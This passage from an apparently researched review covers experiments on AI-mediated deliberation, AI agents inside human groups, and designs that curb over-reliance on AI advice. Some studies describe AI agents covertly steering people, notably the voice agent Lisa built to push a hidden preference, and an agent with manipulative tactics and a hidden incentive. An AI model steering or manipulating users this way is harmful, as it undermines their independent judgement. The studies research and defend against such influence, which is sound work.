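In 75 further groups, members read and rated each other's opinions without a group statement, and their agreement did not change. Something about the common statement therefore seems to have brought people together, but it may not have been the AI's authority. The researchers found similar convergence in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won. This analysis was exploratory and covered the rounds in which the humans had done best, but it suggests that a good statement from either source can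 move opinions.

The researchers also tested the system with a representative sample of 200 people from the UK. Over three weekly sessions, the participants discussed nine questions, and their opinions moved in a consistent direction on five of them. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, for example, and support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit did not change.

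A slant in the AI's statements could have caused such shifts. Tessler and colleagues checked whether opinions moved further in groups whose statements leaned further to one side, and found no significant relationship. This test could miss a slant that was the same in every group, because it relied on differences between groups. All 200 participants used the AI, so there was also no unmediated group to compare with them on the direction of the shifts.

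### The weight of minority views

A statement could please most members by ignoring the rest. To check for this, the researchers used a language model to place every opinion and statement on a line from disagreement to agreement, then calculated how much weight each statement gave to the minority. On average, minorities made up 29% of a group, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29. After the round of criticism, the weight rose to 0.36. If the majority stood at +1 and the minority at -1, this would move the statement from 0.42 to 0.28, slightly closer to the minority.

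The measure is rough, since the positions it gave to people's opinions correlated at only .64 with those people's own ratings. It also describes only the statements, not how people's views changed. Members moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, even though the revised statements gave the minority extra weight.

Other AI summaries may represent minority views less well. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested several LLMs on 3,000 opinions about ten public issues and found that their summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. An organisation that asks an ordinary chatbot to summarise a consultation can't assume it will weight opinions as the Habermas Machine did, which used simulated votes and a round of criticism.

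### Objections and replies

Some critics object to making agreement the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas did not make consensus the purpose of deliberation. It also describes Palomo Hernández's argument that the choice of training data, target and voting rule builds in a particular idea of what deliberation is for. The paper concludes that approval alone is not enough to measure quality, and that participants must also be able to trace and challenge how a statement represents them.

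Tessler and colleagues partly anticipated the first objection. They argue that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account without sharing every view in it. This defence is reasonable, but the system still selects drafts by predicted approval, which could favour vague wording over an honest description of a conflict.

In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a follow-up from 2026, Tessler and others respond to several concerns about fairness. They point out that the voting rule is open to inspection and an organiser could change it to give minorities more influence. They also accept that the model may predict preferences badly for some people, such as those who write in non-standard English, so they propose letting participants see and correct the predicted rankings. This would address part of the demand for traceability, but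 the 2024 experiments did not include it.

The follow-up also describes how the system could serve 1,000 people. They would form 100 tables of ten, and the AI would write a statement for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for everyone. People could inspect the statements at every stage, but the same AI would write all of them, so a small, consistent slant could grow from one stage to the next. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes a more radical way to save participants' time by having AI representatives deliberate for them.

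Another criticism is that the Habermas Machine removes the discussion. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation. Tessler and others agree that people who never meet may not build trust or empathy, but note that privacy also protects them from social pressure. In their surveys, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. This doesn't rule out steering, because people can fail to notice an influence, as Glickman and Sharot found with biased algorithms.

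A newer live moderator interrupts less. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) had an LLM write its own moderation rules from transcripts of earlier discussions and participants' feedback. They tested it with 154 groups of three on three tasks, one of which was to agree on a charity. It wrote 29% fewer words than LLM moderators given instructions by experts, and participants felt more heard and reported less friction. However, the two kinds of moderator worked with different groups at different times, and every group had an AI moderator, so the study can't compare AI moderation with human moderation or with none. On the charity task, the researchers measured whether groups agreed but not which charity they chose, so the results can't show whether the quieter AI steered groups less.

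*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey experiment in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if an AI would run it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. In Beck and colleagues' data-labelling experiment, sceptics caught more of the AI's mistakes. If sceptics stay away, the remaining participants may be less likely to notice when a summary leaves something out.

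## AI agents as members of the group

An AI can also influence a group as an ordinary member, without running the discussion. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a game in which people and LLM agents had to agree on a description of an abstract shape.

### Agreeing on how to describe a shape

Each group had 24 players. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired them at random and showed everyone the same tangram, a figure made of triangles and other simple pieces. Each player described it in one English sentence, then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were in meaning. There was no correct description, but players earned more for higher scores, so they had a reason to describe the tangram as others did.

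The 127 people, recruited at Chinese universities, knew that any partner might be an AI, but not which partners were AIs or how many agents were playing. Consensus was the average similarity between all pairs of players' final sentences, with 1 meaning complete agreement. The last column of the table shows how many of those pairs matched a person with an agent.

| Agents in the group | People | Consensus | Compared with no agents | Mixed pairs |
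|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0.695 | | 0% |
| 12.5% | 21 | 0.751 | 8.0% stronger | 23% |
| 33.3% | 16 | 0.534 | 23.1% weaker | 46% |
| 50% | 12 | 0.594 | 14.5% weaker | 52% |
| 75% | 6 | 0.725 | 4.3% stronger | 39% |

A few agents seemed to help people agree, a larger minority made agreement harder, and a large majority restored it. But players agreed on different kinds of description in the two cases with strong agreement. When agents made up 12.5% of the group, players described the shape as a real thing, using words such as "rabbit" and "sit". When agents made up 75%, players listed the shape's parts, using words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical".

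The mix of pairs explains some of the dip in the middle. If people agreed among themselves, agents agreed among themselves and neither group influenced the other, consensus would still be lowest where mixed pairs are most common. In the 75% group, more than half of all pairs consisted of two agents, which wrote similar sentences from the start. But in the groups with at least 33.3% agents, people did move towards the agents' original descriptions, and they moved further than the agents moved towards theirs. With only three agents in the group, the agents appeared to move further than the people, though this could be chance.

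The 127 people are exactly enough to fill one group for each of the experiment's eight versions. Even two all-human groups might have reached different levels of consensus, and the experiment can't show how different, so the 8.0% increase is much less certain than its p-value of 0.001 suggests. All the groups also described the same shape, and the agents' geometric style might have suited another shape less well.

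### How the agents gained influence

All the agents ran on the same LLM, so their first descriptions were much more alike than people's. The agents' descriptions also changed less, and in the first 20 rounds, people adopted more of their partners' wording than the agents did.

In a simple model of this, descriptions lie on a line, and after each round a person moves 20% of the way towards the partner's description while an agent moves only 5%. The players eventually agree, and on average each agent has four times as much influence as a person on the final description. In a group of eight agents and 16 people, the agents would have two-thirds of the influence, and in a group of 18 agents and six people they would have 92%. The agents' similar starting descriptions add to their influence, because they all pull in one direction while people who see a rabbit, a dancer or a boat pull in several.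 The model can't explain the weak consensus in the middle groups, since its players always agree eventually.

After the game, people reviewed nine of their rounds, guessed whether each partner had been a person or an AI, and rated their willingness to adopt the partner's description. When they thought the partner was an AI, they were less willing in groups with up to 50% agents, but 0.88 points more willing on a five-point scale in the 75% group. Across all groups, people were also more willing to adopt a description that was close to what the whole group was writing.

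Chen and colleagues conclude that people at first resist partners they think are AIs and then yield to pressure to conform. The ratings fit this account but don't establish it, because they come from groups with different shares of agents, not from the same people early and late in the game. The reversal is also based on six people. And people may have guessed "AI" when a description was dull, and rejected the description because it was dull.

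### Why this is not an authority bias

Players in the game didn't know which of them were AIs, and in most groups, suspecting that a partner was an AI counted against that partner's description. The AIs still gained influence because they were similar to one another, consistent and numerous.

The reversal in the 75% group may have a simpler explanation than deference. Each person there had 18 agents and five people as possible partners, so describing triangles paid better than describing a rabbit. People in this group also agreed less with the final description than people in the group with few agents did, so they seem to have adopted it without thinking it was better.

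Automation bias doesn't explain this influence either, because people had no contrary evidence to ignore. Each person responds sensibly to the partners they meet, and the group still ends up with the agents' way of seeing the shape. Warning members not to over-trust AI would therefore do little about this kind of influence.

### More persistent, more accommodating and weaker agents

In three further groups, each with 33.3% agents, the researchers changed how the agents behaved. They estimated how much the agents, rather than people, contributed to the wording of the final descriptions and to the underlying ideas. The ratio of the second estimate to the first is above 1 when agents contributed more to the ideas than to the wording.

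| Agents | Consensus | Ideas-to-wording ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.534 | 0.60 |
| Told to imitate their partners | No significant change | 0.34 |
| Told to keep their own descriptions | 9.6% weaker than with ordinary agents | 1.30 |
| Running on a weaker LLM | 0.725 | 0.46 |

Stubborn agents made it harder for the group to agree but had more influence on the ideas that survived. Accommodating agents had less influence and didn't make agreement any easier. The agents with the weaker LLM couldn't keep their descriptions consistent from round to round, so they had no steady influence and people converged among themselves.

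A more capable agent can therefore be more disruptive, at least when agents make up this share of the group. The test of persistence also implies that when an organisation adds agents to its discussions, a few lines in the agents' instructions, which the other members never see, could change whose ideas prevail.

### Several AIs advising one person

People can also face a group made up entirely of AIs. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 people in Britain and America chat with three GPT-4o agents in four stages and report their opinion and confidence as they went. Some participants faced three agents that disagreed with them throughout, while others faced one that disagreed and two that supported them. In a third version, the two supporters changed sides one after the other, until all three agents disagreed with the participant.

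On questions of fact, unanimous opposition changed opinions fastest and furthest, and it raised confidence more quickly than a single dissenter did. The gradual change of sides worked more slowly, but by the end it had also left people about 0.8 standard deviations more confident than the single dissenter had. Lee and Lee suggest that growing agreement can feel like accumulating evidence. On questions of value, the differences were smaller and less consistent.

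They attribute these effects to the pattern of agreement, regardless of what the agents said. The experiment can't fully separate the two, because three opponents also made more opposing arguments than one did. But some participants held on to their own view more firmly when the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, because they inferred that the agents were coordinating. Others dismissed the supportive agents as "yes-men" and took the dissenter more seriously.

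*More Isn't Always Better* tested how many AI advisers help. Its 348 participants judged 50 cases each, first alone and then with advice from one, three or five AIs. The task was to predict a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. Each AI was right in exactly 70% of cases. The AIs were simple statistical models, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations.

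Three AIs were better than one for predicting income (73.7% correct against 70.6%) and second dates (68% against 64%), but not significantly better for predicting reoffending. Five AIs did not significantly improve accuracy over one on any task. One reason may be that five advisers often split three to two. If they are independent and each right 70% of the time, a three-to-two majority is also right 70% of the time, because two votes on each side cancel out and leave one. Participants were less confident after seeing such a split, and their accuracy did not improve.

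Unanimity had the opposite effect on confidence and made the AIs' errors harder to resist. Participants who started with the right answer kept it 60% to 75% of the time, depending on the task, when two of three AIs contradicted it, but only 21% to 42% of the time when all three did. Following a unanimous panel was often sensible, since these AIs were more accurate when they agreed. Giving the AIs human faces, names and a conversational tone did not significantly affect accuracy or reliance.

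### Why agreement among similar models is weak evidence

Unanimous advice deserves more weight when the advisers could have disagreed. Suppose several AIs answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely beforehand, and each AI is right 70% of the time. The table shows the chance that a unanimous answer is right. In the middle row, the AIs all repeat one shared answer in half the cases and answer independently in the rest.

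| How the AIs' answers are related | Three agree | Five agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 93% | 99% |
| Shared in half of cases | 76% | 74% |
| Always shared | 70% | 70% |

Five copies of one model are no better than a single copy. More surprisingly, the middle row shows that five AIs in agreement are slightly less convincing than three. Independent advisers rarely all agree, so the members of a larger unanimous panel are more likely to be repeating a shared answer.

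Models from different companies can share errors too, as Spiro found with forecasts. Users who ask three chatbots and get the same answer from each may believe they have three confirmations when they have little more than one. Lee and Lee warn of "trust laundering", in which one agent introduces a false source, others repeat it, and users believe it because they have seen it several times. They propose that interfaces show whether agents share sources, and that agents change position only in response to outside evidence, not because other agents have.

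Agents that see each other's answers may also copy them. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) describes a test in which an LLM answers a question after seeing seven other participants give the same wrong answer. The test adapts psychologist Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments, in which people went along with a unanimous wrong majority about 32% of the time. If LLMs conform this way, answers they give separately are better evidence than a consensus they reach by talking.

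### Moral pressure from people and from an AI

People may defer to an AI on facts but expect to make their own moral decisions. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 165 people in Russia and 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. On 12 of the dilemmas, participants heard answers that the researchers had chosen to contradict common moral views.

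In one group, each participant joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same answer, four of them before the participant's turn. Another group heard the answer from what they believed was an AI, though a researcher was playing recordings of a synthetic voice. For a third group, the supposed AI added a sentence or two of justification, such as an appeal to minimising harm. A control group answered without hearing anyone else.

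The researchers scored how far people's answers were from the expected ones, with lower scores meaning more conformity. The average was 1.12 with the human majority, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons, and 1.56 with the AI that gave only answers, which had significantly less influence than either of the others.

Venerina and colleagues treat the AI with reasons and the human majority as equally influential, but each group had only about 40 people. The true difference between the two could plausibly be as large as 0.4, which is almost the whole gap between the human majority and the AI answers without reasons. The paper's explanation of the score is also confusing. The expected answers are described as coming from the control group, which was under no pressure, yet closeness to them counts as conformity. The results make sense only if "expected" means the scripted answers.

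Participants also recorded each answer privately on a form. In the group with actors, 56% of spoken answers differed from the private ones, compared with 2.6% with the AI that gave reasons and 0.8% with the AI that didn't. People often agreed aloud with the human majority without believing it, and several said they feared being judged. One participant who heard the AI answers without reasons asked, "what is AI going to do to me?" The AI that gave reasons seems to have changed what people thought, which could make its influence last longer, although nobody retested them later.

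The AI's justifications may have worked through ordinary persuasion. The actors gave no reasons, so the experiment can't show whether the same justifications would have worked as well coming from a person. The AI's answers had only a weak effect when given without reasons, which suggests that its word alone carried little moral authority. In interviews, people who had heard only the answers called the AI soulless or badly trained, while those who had heard reasons credited it with knowledge of ethics.

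### An AI that knows what the others don't

In the cases so far, people would often have been better off, or at least more independent, if they had deferred less to the AIs. A study led by the University of Mannheim shows the opposite risk. In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) asked 81 student teams to choose the best of four candidates for a pilot's job. Each student received a sheet with six of the ten facts about each candidate. Four of these were on everyone's sheet, and two were on that student's sheet alone.

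This arrangement made the best candidate, Gamma, look worse than the others until people combined their facts.

| Facts considered | Gamma | Each other candidate |
|---|---|---|
| One sheet | 3 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 2 bad |
| Two sheets combined | 5 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 4 bad |
| All three sheets | 7 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 6 bad |

Teams had up to 30 minutes to talk face to face. Some teams had three people. Others had three people and Alex, a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 that knew all 40 facts and recommended Gamma. In the remaining teams, Alex replaced the third person and had only that person's sheet, so it recommended one of the wrong candidates. The researchers told teams that Alex had relevant information, but not how much.

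| Team | Teams | Chose Gamma | Accepted Alex's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 25 | 28% | |
| Three people and a fully informed Alex | 28 | 68% | 79% |
| Two people and a partly informed Alex | 28 | 29% | 41% |

The percentages for accepting the recommendation exclude a few teams. Teams without AI chose the correct candidate, Gamma, only slightly more often than the 25% expected from guessing, and most of those that did had a member who preferred Gamma before the discussion. When teams had the fully informed Alex, success no longer depended on whether a member had initially preferred Gamma. If these teams had given Alex's recommendation less weight, more of them would probably have chosen the wrong candidate.

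The partly informed Alex was harder to use well because its recommendation was wrong, but it had eight facts that neither person had. Teams were right to reject the recommendation. They discussed Alex's facts at length, yet mostly returned to their original preferences. Zercher and colleagues describe those facts as necessary for the task, but by the count above, two people who combined their own sheets could already see that Gamma was best. Teams failed mainly at combining the facts, and distrust of the AI can explain only part of that failure.

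Students rated their trust in Alex, the AI teammate, at 3.47 out of 5 when it was fully informed and 3.21 when it was partly informed. The researchers attribute the difference to "social validation", people's tendency to trust a fact more when someone else can confirm it. Every fact from the fully informed Alex was also on at least one person's sheet, so a teammate could confirm it. The partly informed Alex had eight facts that no one else could confirm. The University of Mannheim's *AI as a Team Member* (2026), a summary of the study, states that trust arose only when members could understand and verify the AI's contributions.

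That explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it separately. The fully informed Alex also gave better advice, which alone could have increased trust, and it worked with teams of three instead of two. Its instructions included the rule for choosing, which was to count good and bad facts equally. Teams most often asked Alex how much particular facts mattered, so some of the benefit may have come from the rule.

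The study had no fully informed human member for comparison, so it doesn't measure AI authority bias. An earlier laboratory experiment, *AI Agents as Team Members* (Dennis, Lakhiwal and Sachdeva, 2023), comes closer. It varied whether a team member was a person or an AI, and participants rated the AI higher in ability and integrity.

An AI member without the missing facts may not help. In the master's thesis *The Impact of AI Agents as Participants in Group Decision-Making*, Hsu (2026) gave groups of three people a similar task with an agent that asked for information, combined it, did both, or stayed out of the discussion. The groups whose agent stayed out were the most accurate. The agent's questions brought out more unshared facts but also gave members more to keep track of. Similarly, extra information did not improve decisions in Alsobay's experiment.

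The Mannheim teams could have found out which version of Alex they had from the number of facts it could list about each candidate. The fully informed version could list ten, while the partly informed one could list only six, no more than each student had. Of the 22 teams that got the complete list from the fully informed Alex, 18 chose Gamma.

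## Measures tested against over-trust

Warning people about automation bias or telling pilots they were accountable had only limited effects. Many researchers have since changed the procedure, for example by giving the AI a different role or having people answer before they see its advice.

### Taking the moderator role away from the AI

An AI moderator can steer a group through its summaries, its choice of who speaks and its calls for agreement. A proposal that the summary leaves out may never come up again, and an early call for agreement favours whichever proposal is ahead at the time. The role can also lead people to give the AI's statements more weight, because they tend to treat a moderator's summary as the official account of the group's view. If a person moderated instead, the AI could still contribute as a member or an assistant, but without these powers.

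According to *Designing AI-Supported Focus Groups*, an AI's mistakes do the most damage when it hosts the session, because the group may follow its agenda even when it has misread the discussion. But an AI that works in the background also affects which subjects the group explores if it suggests follow-up questions to a human moderator, and a list of topics still to cover can push the moderator to close a subject early. Having a human moderator read out the AI's summaries would therefore remove little of its influence.

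No published experiment seems to have changed only an AI's role, kept its messages the same and measured what the group decided. *Designing AI-Supported Focus Groups* lists controlled comparisons of an AI as host, visible co-host and background tool as future work. Vuk and colleagues came close by giving one bot four labels, but they counted arguments rather than measuring decisions. Their bot also behaved the same way under every label, so it never had a moderator's powers.

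Some evidence suggests that an adviser's formal role alone has little influence. In *Understanding Social Influence on Decision-Making in Human-AI Teams*, Zhong (2024) tested formal authority, which comes from a role, separately from real authority over outcomes. Giving human or AI advisers formal authority did not significantly change people's decisions. Participants made worse decisions when an authority figure had the power to punish them, and AIs with this power had about as much influence as humans.

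This suggests that renaming an AI moderator "assistant" would achieve little if it still wrote the summaries and decided when to end the discussion. The comparison is loose, though, because moderators rarely punish anyone, and their control over a discussion may work differently.

### What a group may lose without an AI moderator

Removing the AI could also have a drawback. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 138 groups of three chose the best of three candidates for a university post. As in the Mannheim experiment, some facts were on only one member's sheet. The three sheets pointed to different candidates, so members had to combine their facts to find the best one.

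In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 read the chat. After new messages, it rated how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for an alternative. If the highest rating was above 70 out of 100, it sent that kind of message. It had no access to the facts on the sheets, so it could not give the group the answer. Some groups received these messages in the shared chat, while in others each member received them privately from their own AI assistant.

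| AI's messages | Groups | All three members chose the best candidate | Private facts shared about that candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 32.6% | 1.7 |
| Sent privately to each member | 46 | 56.5% | 1.9 |
| Sent to the whole group | 46 | 56.5% | 2.3 |

Both versions helped significantly, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, so a two-to-one vote for that candidate counted as a failure. Groups with the AI had more than four times the odds of a unanimous vote. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from persuading the third member in groups where two already favoured the best candidate.

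Alsobay and colleagues found no such improvement on a similar task. They used larger groups and an older model, but nobody has tested whether either difference explains the conflicting results.

The private assistants in Córdova's experiment did as well as the public AI moderator, although no AI spoke to the group as a whole. An organisation might therefore be able to give the moderator role to a person and keep much of the AI's help. But the private assistants still summarised the discussion for each member, so they had some of a moderator's influence, and the other members could not see it.

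### An AI at the table or in a side room

Private influence is harder to challenge. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (Johnson, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 18 pairs of friends, colleagues or partners discussed three school-planning problems by video with a voice agent called Lisa. The researchers had designed Lisa to nudge people gently towards a hidden preference in each discussion.

Each pair used three versions of the software. In one, the agent appeared at a virtual table with the pair and could speak during pauses. In another, it stayed at the edge of the screen until someone invited it in. In the third, it was absent from the main discussion, but each person could talk to it in a private room and report back.

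When the agent took part in the discussion, people openly disagreed with it, and a sceptical partner often prompted the other to question it too. But they were also as polite to it as they would be to a colleague. They turned to it during lulls and asked it to confirm things they had already agreed on, which gave it more chances to argue for its preference. Some admitted to being gentler with it than they would have been alone, because their partner was watching.

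In the private rooms, people seldom argued with the agent. They left if they disliked its answer and accepted it if it seemed to support their own idea. One pair had agreed on cultural experiences as the theme of a school programme. One of them proposed a Japanese tea ceremony to the agent, which suggested linking it to trade routes. Both came back from their rooms talking about trade, and this set the direction for the rest of the discussion.

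Participants also used the private rooms to work against each other. In one pair, both people asked the agent to help them defeat the other's position, and one wanted an argument that would "destroy their reasoning". Participants regularly reported only the parts of the agent's answers that supported their own side.

Participants who had been assigned strong opinions reported watching for the agent's errors more closely when it waited at the edge than when it was in a private room. Yet people's ratings of its influence on the final decision did not differ significantly between the three versions. People may not have noticed the agent's private influence, or the agent may have had equal influence in all three versions. Johnson and colleagues changed the agent's position and people's control over it together, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered.

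An off switch also seems less useful to a group than to one person. Most pairs who invited the agent in from the edge never sent it back, even when it visibly frustrated them. Removing it meant negotiating with a partner who might want it to stay, and one person who sent it away had to explain why. Johnson and colleagues suggest that software could show other group members some trace of each private conversation, which might make influence easier to spot.

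### Recommender, analyst or devil's advocate

The role of an AI can also determine what kind of help it gives. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, had 140 people sort 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. Everyone answered first, saw the AI's contribution and then gave a final answer. The AI had one of three roles:

- The recommender gave its own answer and highlighted words for and against it.
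- The analyst highlighted evidence for and against every category and marked the two most likely ones, without recommending either.
- The devil's advocate showed only evidence against the person's first answer, even when the AI agreed with it, and pointed out an alternative.

The researchers also varied the AI's accuracy and told participants what it was. One AI was more accurate than people working alone, who were right about 80% of the time, and the other was less accurate.

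| | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 65% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate final answers | With the recommender | With the analyst, though significantly better only than with the devil's advocate |
| Over-reliance | Lower with the devil's advocate than with the analyst | Lower with the analyst and the devil's advocate than with the recommender |
| Under-reliance | Lowest with the recommender | Highest with the devil's advocate |

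A recommendation is easy to follow, which helps when the AI is better than the person and harms when it is worse. Ma and colleagues suggest that an AI could give a recommendation when it is confident and only an analysis when it is not. This approach depends on how well the AI's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and LLMs' confidence does so only moderately well.

Ma and colleagues counted every wrong final answer on an item the AI got wrong as over-reliance, so their figures include ordinary mistakes. There were three categories, so people could be wrong without agreeing with the AI, and in two of the roles the AI never stated its answer. The better AI was wrong on only two of the 20 items, so its over-reliance figures depend on those two.

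People were reluctant to keep working with the devil's advocate at either level of accuracy, and with the more accurate AI they found it more mentally demanding than the analyst. The experiment tested individuals rather than groups. It also changed the content of the AI's messages along with its role, so it supports changing what the AI does more than just renaming its role.

### AI dissent against AI advice

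A devil's advocate may be more useful in a group, where members can be reluctant to object. People who play this role often argue weakly for a position they don't hold, and may worry about annoying their colleagues. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate* (2024), Chiang, Lu and colleagues gave the role to GPT-3.5-turbo, an early LLM, so that no member had to risk annoying the others.

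The 350 participants worked in 120 groups that each started with three members. They predicted whether defendants would reoffend, with advice from an AI called RiskComp. For each of eight cases, members answered alone, saw RiskComp's prediction, discussed the case by text and answered again, and the majority decided the group's answer.

The researchers trained RiskComp without any cases of Black defendants who had few earlier offences. In the eight cases, its average accuracy was 37.5% for these defendants and 62.5% for everyone else. The practice cases included no such defendants, so participants had no chance to discover the weakness.

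Some groups had no devil's advocate. In the others, the devil's advocate argued against either RiskComp's prediction or the majority's first answer. One version posted three short criticisms at the start and nothing more. The interactive version checked each message for an argument supporting the position it opposed, and challenged any it found.

Of these designs, only the interactive advocate that argued against RiskComp significantly improved accuracy, by 0.135 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269). A right-or-wrong score has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so this is roughly 7 percentage points at most, or about half a case out of eight. No design significantly reduced over-reliance. The silent advocate against RiskComp may have reduced under-reliance, and the interactive versions may have led to less over-reliance than the silent ones, but both results fell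 just short of statistical significance.

Even the gain in accuracy is weak evidence. Chiang and colleagues made 12 comparisons, testing four designs against the control group on three outcomes. Only one was significant, with a p-value of .047. If none of the designs had any effect, about 0.6 of the 12 comparisons would still be significant by chance, on average.

Groups with this advocate wrote about 200 more words than groups without one. Members of the groups with an advocate rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in the groups without one. They also had the lowest opinion of their own performance, although they were the most accurate. Constant argument may have made them feel the discussion was going badly.

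The advocate sometimes generated repetitive comments or questions that nobody had the facts to answer, and some groups started to ignore it. A current LLM would probably argue better, but it would still need information about where the advice is likely to fail. This advocate had only RiskComp's predictions, so it could not warn a group that RiskComp's training data included no case like theirs.

The advocates that argued against the majority had little effect. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the advocates were not persuasive enough, or that they made group members less confident and so less willing to talk.

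### AI dissent against other people

Two experiments from South Korea used AI dissent to ease the pressure that senior colleagues put on a junior one. No AI recommended an answer in either experiment, so they don't measure reliance on AI.

*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied 48 people in 12 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". Each group chose an employee to promote and a company to hire. The instructions favoured a safe choice for seniors and a bold one for juniors, and the seniors would also decide whether the junior received a bonus. In one of each group's two discussions, GPT-4o posted a counterargument to the emerging consensus about every eight messages.

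Juniors' satisfaction with the outcome rose from 4.08 to 4.96 on a seven-point scale, and seniors' rose from 5.72 to 6.19. Juniors did not feel significantly safer about disagreeing.

A second paper, *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), reports on 96 people in 24 groups. Half the groups had the same kind of AI as in the 2025 paper. These are probably the same 12 groups, because the juniors' safety scores with the AI have the same average (4.08) and standard deviation in both papers. So the two papers should not count as separate confirmations of the benefit.

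In the other 12 groups, the junior could also send the AI a private message, which it reworded and posted as its own. Only the junior knew the AI did this. The feature was meant to let juniors disagree without risk of the seniors recognising them. But juniors' sense of safety was 3.17 with this feature, compared with 4.25 in discussions without AI, and they felt more marginalised and less influential.

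Interviews suggest one reason was that juniors watched the seniors dismiss their ideas. Some seniors said they had ignored the messages because they came from an AI. This is the opposite of AI authority bias, although no group in the experiment saw the same messages under a person's name. A colleague's real objection may have carried less weight because it seemed to come from a machine.

Across the experiment, about 80% of decisions matched the seniors' preference. The AI's counterarguments made discussions more satisfying, but there is little sign that they changed what groups decided.

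### Answering first and forced checks

Answering before seeing an AI's advice made trainee teachers less susceptible to misleading advice. Answering first may not be enough by itself, since everyone in Ma's experiment did so and the AI's role still affected over-reliance.

Answering first can also make people stick to their answer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten existing datasets in which people made decisions with an AI's advice, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to recognising faked videos. When the AI was right and the person was wrong, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the person was right, people kept their answer 80% of the time. They resisted bad advice mostly by resisting advice in general. The datasets don't show how the same people would have treated advice they saw before answering, so answering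 first may not be the cause.

Requiring people to answer before they see the AI's advice is one kind of "cognitive forcing function", a design that makes people think before they can accept advice. Other kinds make them wait for the advice or ask for it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) designed three forcing functions in *To Trust or to Think*. They assumed that people rarely examine each recommendation and instead form a general rule about when to follow the AI, and that a forcing function interrupts their use of that rule.

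The checks significantly reduced over-reliance compared with only showing people an explanation. But people tended to trust and like a system less when they performed better with it. An organisation that chooses software by asking staff what they like could therefore reject the designs that help most.

*To Trust or to Think* found that the checks mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking (a high "need for cognition"). The people most inclined to accept an answer without thinking may therefore gain the least. One thoughtful member might be enough to keep a group from accepting an error, but only if the others listened.

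### Explanations that help or mislead

Buçinca and colleagues note that explanations do not appear to reduce over-reliance on AI, and that some studies suggest they increase it. In principle, an explanation should let people check an AI's reasoning and reject its advice when the reasoning is poor.

Leaving out part of the explanation may work better, because people have to fill the gap themselves. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on incorrect suggestions.

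People can check the answers to both tasks themselves, for example by adding up the lengths along a path and seeing whether another is shorter. Most readers could not fill in the missing half of an explanation of a political forecast, so the result may not carry over to such forecasts.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested another approach, an interface that pointed out an AI agent's manipulative tactics to users. People who saw it rated the agent's advice as more biased and doubted its good faith, though not necessarily its competence. They still rated the advice lower than the other participants did after both groups had learned about the agent's hidden incentive. These results are ratings of trust, so they don't show whether the interface changed what people did. Trust in AI in general also fell in both groups, so encountering one manipulative agent could make people reject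 sound advice from other agents.

### Separate judgements and a human tiebreaker

If people cannot tell good AI advice from bad, another option is not to show them any. Berger and colleagues propose a "hybrid confirmation tree", in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; if not, a second person, who also has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

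They used the unaided answers in the ten datasets to calculate how accurate this would have been, and compared that with the accuracy of people who had received the AI's advice. The separate procedure was more accurate in every dataset, by 4.45 percentage points overall (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The difference arose in cases where the first person and the AI disagreed.

| Who settled the disagreement | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Rejected the AI's answer when it was wrong |
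|---|---|---|
| The first person, after seeing the AI's advice | 34% | 80% |
| A second person, without seeing it | 71% | 47% |

Compared with advice, the tiebreaker was 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. It therefore reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. If the two accuracy differences stayed the same, the tiebreaker would be the better choice whenever the AI was right more than about 53% of the time.

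The tiebreakers rejected few wrong answers partly because the same cases are often hard for both people and AIs. If the first person and the AI make the same mistake, the case never reaches a second person.

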